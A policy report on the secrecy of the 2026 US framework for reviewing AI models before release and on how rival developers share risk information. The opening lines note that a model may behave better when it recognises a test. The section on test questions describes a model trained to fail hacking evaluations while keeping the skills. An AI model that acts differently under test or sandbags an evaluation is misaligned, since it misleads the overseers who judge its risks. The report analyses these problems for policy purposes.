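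Overlap between training data and a test of dangerous knowledge can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may have memorized the answers. Overlap with a test of behavior can make the model look safer than it is, if it recognizes the scenario and behaves better than it otherwise would. Readers need the overlap for each test because they could not tell from one figure for the whole dataset which results to distrust.

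## The unpublished US framework for reviewing new models

Since the end of July 2026, the US federal government has had written rules for examining the most capable AI models before release, but it refuses to publish them. In California, by contrast, the state wants disclosure and a company is resisting it.

President Trump ordered the rules on June 2. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, requires agencies to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, including a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA, which also received the companies' cryptography findings, decides which models are covered.

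The order also tells agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask whether a model it is building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it
- help the government choose those partners, whose early access is meant to improve the security of critical infrastructure

The order does not authorize mandatory licensing. It classifies the measuring process but does not mention classifying the framework. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out that the arrangement closely resembles a mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025.

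### Who has read the framework

An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials briefed a group of companies that included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, and told them that the government would not publish the framework. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to this. Gold (2026) writes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that smaller and open-source developers have mostly been left out of the discussions.

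Some details of the framework have leaked. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people who said it would cover top American models and exempt any model whose weights people can download. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) reports, citing Axios, that the government will review models in secure environments and that the developer's own staff will have only limited use of them during the review. People outside the government cannot confirm either account without the framework's text.

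There is no public list of participants. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and that nobody has to publish the results of a review or disclose who took part. The government was already examining new models before it finished the framework. Forlini (2026), in *Baffling*, reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model that month.

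### The government's reasons

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not answer when asked in August why it was keeping the framework private. In September, the White House argued that there were legitimate reasons to keep parts of the evaluation confidential, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*.

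Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In its *Complaint* (2026), it accuses the government of deciding which models companies may release, and to whom, "almost entirely in secret." The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

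Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's letter of October 30, which lists 30 relevant records and withholds all of them:

| Records | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, privileged government discussions |
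| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged government discussions |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The government cites business secrets only for the messages, not for the framework itself. It cites them because it identified the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. Business secrecy and security are both plausible reasons to withhold the messages, since an AI company's rivals would be interested in a list of its biggest customers, and spies would be interested in a list of organizations with early access to a powerful hacking tool.

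The government says disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security." That may be true of some passages, but the government says it cannot release any part of the document, which is only seven pages long and so probably contains few actual test questions. The claim about privileged discussions also looks doubtful, because that privilege mainly protects advice given before a decision, and courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide policies they have adopted.

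A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether the government can safely release some of them. That would be a useful check, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security, and few could tell whether the NSA's tests are any good. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's claims by early November.

In the list of withheld records, the messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, so the government was approving partners five weeks before the framework's date.

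### What a favorable review is worth

Secrecy about a test makes its results less useful, even if the test is excellent. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new models could do serious damage in an attacker's hands. A demanding test catches 27 of these and a weak test catches 3. Neither flags any of the 70 harmless models.

| What outsiders know | Cleared models that are dangerous | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
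|---|---|---|
| The test was demanding | 3 of 73 | 4% |
| The test was weak | 27 of 97 | 28% |
| The test was one or the other, with equal probability | 30 of 170 | 18% |

If the government uses the demanding test but keeps it secret, outsiders will think a cleared model is more than four times as likely to be dangerous as it is. If it uses the weak test, they will trust cleared models too much. They also cannot push for a better test, because they don't know which one the government uses.

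If the government hides the results too, outsiders learn nothing from the review and their estimate stays at 30%. They cannot treat a model's release as a good sign. Participation is voluntary, so the developer may have skipped the review or released the model after reviewers found it dangerous.

### Questions, thresholds and results

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions, which the NSA has good reason to withhold for as long as it uses them. If the NSA tests models on unpatched flaws in real software, the questions are instructions for an attack. An adversary could also study harmless questions to see which kinds of attack the agency had not thought of. And because a high score in this review brings extra scrutiny, a developer that knew the questions might train its model to fail them while leaving its other hacking skills intact.

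The threshold is less sensitive. The government could describe it in general terms, such as "able to break into a well-defended company network without human help," without telling an attacker anything useful. A developer might try to stay just below a published threshold, but participating developers can already ask whether a given model is covered. If they ask about enough models, they can work out roughly where the threshold lies. Secrecy then hides it mainly from the public and companies outside the framework.

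The results are sensitive before release because thieves who learn that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking will know what to steal. After release, anyone can try the model, and the general result reveals little, unlike the details of an unfixed hole in its safeguards. If a company released a model despite a bad result, publishing that result would embarrass the company and the officials who reviewed the model, but neither security nor competition would be a good reason to hide it.

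Neither the standard in the US framework for reviewing new AI models nor the results of the reviews are public. Other regulators publish more. American bank regulators publish their rating system but keep each bank's rating confidential, partly because a bad rating could start a run on the bank. Car safety regulators publish both their crash tests and the results.

### The 2024 agreements

The US government used to publish more about its tests of AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. The institute was part of NIST, a civilian agency. SC Media reports that the institute would also give the companies feedback on making their models safer. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding, and the institute planned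 to work on the feedback with its British counterpart.

The two institutes published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. For example, o1 solved 45% of 40 publicly available hacking challenges, while the best other model tested solved 35%. Because the challenges were public, outsiders could judge how hard they were. The reports compared models with one another and did not set a pass mark.

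The American institute has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

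Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A lack of staff may therefore partly explain the silence, though writing up a finished test takes little work compared with running it.

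The June order gives the NSA the leading role in measuring models' hacking ability, and the NSA tends to publish much less. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy. He thought this overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

### What the UK published

On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can practice attacks. The institute disclosed that:

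- both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed
- GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168
- the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded
- the network was hardened, and its designers had not planted a way in
- the models' safeguards were off and nobody was actively defending the network
- a setup error had given the models extra access at the start

An attacker couldn't learn from this how to break into anything, but readers can use it to judge both the models and the test. They can see that the test was hard, because an earlier model always failed it, and that the result might not hold against a company with a security team on duty. They can also allow for the setup error, which outsiders couldn't do if the same error occurred in a secret American review.

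The report is also relevant to the argument that companies share more when governments promise confidentiality. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, calls the order's protections critical for developers who worry that public-records requests could expose their models. But OpenAI gave the British institute access to models without their safeguards, and the institute still published the results. OpenAI may have minded publication less than usual because the findings supported the "critical" cybersecurity rating it had given both models.

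### Companies and the rules they follow

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, argues that the public can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are relevant or any good. The public also can't see which companies are helping to shape the framework. If the companies under review influence the rules, they may get rules that suit them, and secrecy makes this hard to detect.

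The evidence on whether companies shaped the framework is mixed. The order told agencies to design it with developers, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the August 4 meeting. This suggests that they did not write it, though they may have influenced it in earlier conversations or asked for changes afterwards. It is also unclear whether the reported exemption for open-weight models came from lobbying. Officials may instead have reasoned that these models are less capable, or that a review is of little use once anyone can download a model.

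On September 9, more than two dozen groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked for the framework to be published. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may need to withhold some portions, but ask for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argue that briefing only the largest companies puts smaller ones at a disadvantage and that Congress needs the text while it works on AI legislation. The request is modest, and the government could meet most of it without releasing any test questions.

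Secrecy also makes it harder to detect favoritism. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* argues that the administration has retaliated against AI companies before and has not earned the public's trust. If officials treated a company harshly, it could not easily show that they had held a rival to a lower standard. A company that fears such treatment may not feel free to refuse a review. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only," and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute made a similar complaint to Semafor.

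In Semafor's *View*, the technology columnist partly defends the secrecy. He accepts that secret tests do not inspire confidence, and that nobody approves drugs or cars this way. But he thinks the government's real aim is to learn early what new models can do, including in offensive hacking, and that it would want to keep this private anyway. He also suspects that the government does not yet have a good testing method to hide. If he is right about the aim, the government has a reasonable case for keeping its findings secret, but the review is not mainly a safety test and should not reassure people. The secrecy is protecting officials from embarrassment if they do not yet have a good method.

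By December 5, the government still had not published the framework. It has been more open about a separate accord, which OpenAI's president signed in September. After meeting with six companies on December 3, the White House announced that the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

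Congress may make reviews compulsory. On November 10, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a bill that would require developers to give the NSA access to certain models before release, along with information about their training and safety tests. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. Gottheimer argues that private evaluators lack the security clearances to do this work. If the NSA kept its standards secret, it could delay a model or allow its release without the public learning why.

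## Sharing risk information among rival developers

AI companies also share some risk data with each other. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work on several companies' models, so a company that finds one can protect more people by telling its rivals. The best-known channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

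### What the Forum's members may share

All the Forum's members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* limits the exchange to members and to three categories:

- **vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data
- **threats**, such as who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how
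- **capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, hacking or acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety or security, such as testing models and detecting attacks. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with competition law, but describes them only in general terms. Limits on use are hard to enforce because a researcher who learns what a rival's unreleased model can do will still know it when planning the next product.

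Some evidence suggests that members use the channel. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that they have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said in May that this had led to "concrete safety and security improvements," but gave no examples or numbers. It could safely publish how many reports members had shared in each category, which would show whether they exchange evidence of dangerous capabilities or mostly jailbreaks.

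The best-documented use concerns distillation, the copying of models through their output. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such copying. OpenAI confirmed its participation, and the others declined to comment. Copies without safeguards are a security risk, but US officials reportedly estimate that unauthorized distillation also costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, so members would have had a reason to cooperate even if they cared only about money.

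### Who stays outside

Information can circulate among the Forum's six members without reaching a government, an independent researcher or another developer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup belongs to the Forum. In testimony to Congress, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole (2026), distinguished the private channel from the Forum's website, where it publishes more general material. In May 2026, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments and planned to start with other AI companies when it widened the group.

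Sharing risk information privately can help developers make AI safer without helping anyone else assess the risks. If six companies share details of a jailbreak and quietly block it, their users are better protected, but outsiders still don't know how common such vulnerabilities are. Outsiders also may not be able to tell whether all six companies already know about a danger or nobody has found it.

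OpenAI researchers had noticed the improvised message boards by May 2026, and an early warning about them would have fitted the agreement's third category. The Frontier Model Forum's page of documents on the subject, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists nothing later than May 12, so it doesn't show whether the other five members heard about the message boards before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Helping a rival

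An example with invented numbers shows why companies might share too little. Suppose each of the six members finds one flaw that affects all their models. Learning of another company's finding is worth $500,000, and sharing one's own costs $200,000 in lost advantage. If everyone shares, each company receives five findings worth $2.5 million, for a net gain of $2.3 million. A member that quietly keeps its own finding still receives the other five and gains the full $2.5 million, but if all six do this, none of them gains anything.

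In a group of six developers, the others would eventually notice if one never contributed, but they would have much more trouble noticing if it shared only its least valuable findings, because they wouldn't know what else it had found.

The cost of sharing also depends on the kind of information. A rival can do little with a jailbreak except block it, but a test showing that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at hacking reveals how far ahead its developer is. If disclosing that result costs more than $2.5 million, the company in the example would keep it secret even if all the others shared theirs. A voluntary exchange is therefore likely to collect more jailbreaks than evidence of dangerous capabilities, although that evidence may matter more for judging risk.

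### Leaving a record

Fear of liability discourages developers from both sending and receiving warnings. A warning can later prove in court that the sender knew about a danger, and a recipient that ignored it can no longer claim it didn't know.

The Forum argues that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because such a duty would lead companies to share less. This makes sense for near misses and odd behavior that may prove insignificant. But the exemption is also what one would expect an industry group to want, and companies should not be able to use it to avoid existing duties. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California, whether or not it has told its rivals.

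### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as agreements to fix prices, as automatically illegal. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Both the government and customers can sue, and customers can claim three times their losses.

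Sharing jailbreaks poses much less antitrust risk than fixing prices. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law firm's analysis, compares it to exchanging warnings about cyberattacks, which US enforcers have accepted since 2014. The analysis considers discussions of model capabilities, release dates and training investment riskier. The Forum's third category is therefore both legally riskier and more commercially sensitive than the other two.

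Just Security reports that company lawyers often stop researchers from contacting their counterparts at other labs. Official advice on a proposed collaboration can take months, and in late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it. The article recommends legislation that its authors helped to develop, but it concedes that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

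Others doubt that antitrust law is much of an obstacle. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for weeks and did not think it needed a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*.

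This disagreement is partly about different kinds of cooperation. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) explains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a waiver so that rival labs could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Such limits resemble an agreement to restrict output, which is much harder to defend than an exchange of warnings. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging." PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller companies share his concern that a waiver would strengthen the largest firms.

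Rival developers face a real legal risk when they discuss how fast to develop AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The lawsuit may make lawyers more nervous about all contact between labs, but it does not show that exchanging jailbreaks is illegal.

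### How cybersecurity centers manage it

Banks, power companies and hospitals have faced similar obstacles in exchanging warnings about cyberattacks. Since the late 1990s, American industries have set up information sharing and analysis centers for this purpose. Many of these centers remove the name of the company that reports an attack. They also commonly use the Traffic Light Protocol, in which the sender's label determines how far a warning may travel:

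| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals in the exchange |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | The same people, plus clients who need it |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A bank could report its own losses under a red label and the attacker's internet address under a green one. The labels are a form of tiered disclosure, but they depend on trust because they are not legally binding by themselves.

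In 2014, the US competition authorities announced that competition rules should not prevent companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Some companies remained unsure, partly because the statement did not stop private lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted such sharing from competition law, protected companies from certain other lawsuits, and kept what they gave the government out of public-records requests. These protections expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews them. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has voted to extend them through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, which was stuck in the Senate in November.

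The 2015 law does not cover most AI risks, and the centers' methods would only partly suit them. A bank can report an attacker's address without revealing much about itself, but a developer that reports a dangerous capability discloses a fact about its own product. Removing the company's name may not hide where the report came from, because there are so few leading developers.

Even so, a center for AI could include the governments and smaller developers that the Forum leaves out. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for one. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends that the Department of Homeland Security set it up so that developers and national security agencies can exchange threat intelligence. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists, who ranked information and incident sharing second in importance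 and sixth in cost-effectiveness among ways to improve AI security.

### The Schiff–Banks bill

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed an antitrust exemption specifically for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including weapons development, loss of control and theft or distillation by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Companies could exchange information about these risks if they acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. They could also agree to delay a model if they first notified the Justice Department's antitrust division. Exchanges of price or cost information would remain illegal.

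A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove in court that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action served another purpose. This would discourage abuse, but it could make the exemption hard to use for distillation, where labs want to protect their revenue as well as the public. Recipients would also need internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

The bill would do little to inform anyone outside the exchange. Companies would not have to tell the government what information they had exchanged. If they agreed to delay a model, their notice would have to describe the specific danger, but the public could not obtain the notice. The bill lets officials use the notice "solely" to decide whether to seek a court order against the companies. Read literally, this would stop the antitrust division from warning the agencies that deal with biological weapons or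 cyberattacks. Lawmakers could fix that by adding a sentence allowing the division to pass a notice to the relevant security agency.

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. Enacting an exemption would also test whether antitrust law is the reason companies have stayed silent. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" if an exemption became law (quoted in Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

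### Promises to share

AI companies promised to share risk information well before the Forum's agreement. In voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, they undertook to tell each other and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 16 companies that signed. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Four of the questions concerned sharing:

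- whether the company shares information with other companies
- whether it shares information with governments
- whether it takes part in a forum or other mechanism for sharing
- whether that mechanism shares information about risks

The average score across all 30 questions was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. The Forum's six members took the top six places, each with at least 60%. But the four questions on sharing account for only 13 percentage points of the total, so the ranking mostly reflects other subjects.

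Like the transparency index, the study counted only public evidence, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. The researchers acknowledge that a company may not be free to disclose what it has told a government or a rival. They recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publicly report what they did about each one. A company could do this without revealing the information it had shared.

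Companies' own safety frameworks do not promise much more. In late 2025, the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Under Google's framework, as revised in February 2025, if a model reaches a danger threshold and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with, the company only "aims" to inform the appropriate government authorities, subject to considerations about proprietary information. It "may" also tell other organizations. Google can therefore withhold details for commercial reasons even when it has concluded that the public is at risk.

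The White House accord of September 2026 has more definite deadlines, but they concern companies' internal controls. CNA reports that the companies agreed to have minimum standards for these controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These steps may improve each company's practices without giving it any information about its rivals' problems.

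### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Rival developers can test the safety of each other's models and publish the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own tests for misbehavior on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies published their findings that August.

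Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as its own. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. A company has little reason to flatter a competitor, so these favorable findings are more convincing than if each company had reported them about itself.

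The exercise avoided several obstacles to sharing. Neither company had to reveal its training methods or plans, and testing a product that anyone can buy raises few concerns under competition law. The companies also completed the exercise despite a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and withdrew its general access to Claude, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

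But the companies tested only released models, so the results provided no warning before release. OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 when the findings appeared. The tests also could not show how either company used unreleased models or monitored them. And each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind, which makes direct comparisons difficult.

### What nuclear operators share

The Forum says AI companies can learn from the nuclear energy industry. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. They recovered without serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. When a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, they made a similar mistake, and the reactor partly melted down.

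American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its inspectors visit each plant roughly every two years, usually with experienced staff from other companies. They watch people work, interview them and grade the plant. INPO doesn't make its reports or grades public, but it circulates lessons from incidents throughout the industry, and chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare.

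This secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to be frank, but companies also had self-interested reasons to cooperate with INPO. The political scientist Joseph Rees called them "hostages of each other," because one bad accident could turn the public against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator help pay for a major accident at any plant, potentially more than $100 million per reactor. The industry's insurer considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade costs a company money even though the grade is secret.

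A government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also backs INPO. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly warned the Philadelphia Electric Company about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. In 1987, the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing letter, and its two top executives soon left. INPO's private pressure evidently worked better once the regulator had acted. Until then, people living near Peach Bottom did not know what the industry's own inspectors thought of the plant.

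AI companies would find it harder to inspect each other than nuclear plant operators have through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). When INPO was founded in 1979, most American electricity companies were regional monopolies and had little to lose by showing each other how they worked. INPO survived when some states later introduced competition, but electricity is the same whichever plant produces it, whereas an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic could learn how to build a better product. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, as METR did when it pooled data from four companies.

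AI companies also share less of the cost of one another's accidents than nuclear operators do. A disaster at one company might bring regulation for all, but its rivals would not have to help pay for the damage and might gain its customers. Lawmakers could change this by making the largest developers contribute to a common compensation fund. INPO's standards would be harder to copy, because nuclear engineers largely agree on what a well-run plant looks like, whereas AI developers are still working out how to control their systems.

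The public can still learn about nuclear plants despite INPO's secrecy, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carries out its own inspections and publishes most of the results. No American agency does the same for AI developers.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an industry body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that they want to model it on the private organization that oversees American brokers. That organization answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. The AI companies hope to launch theirs by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
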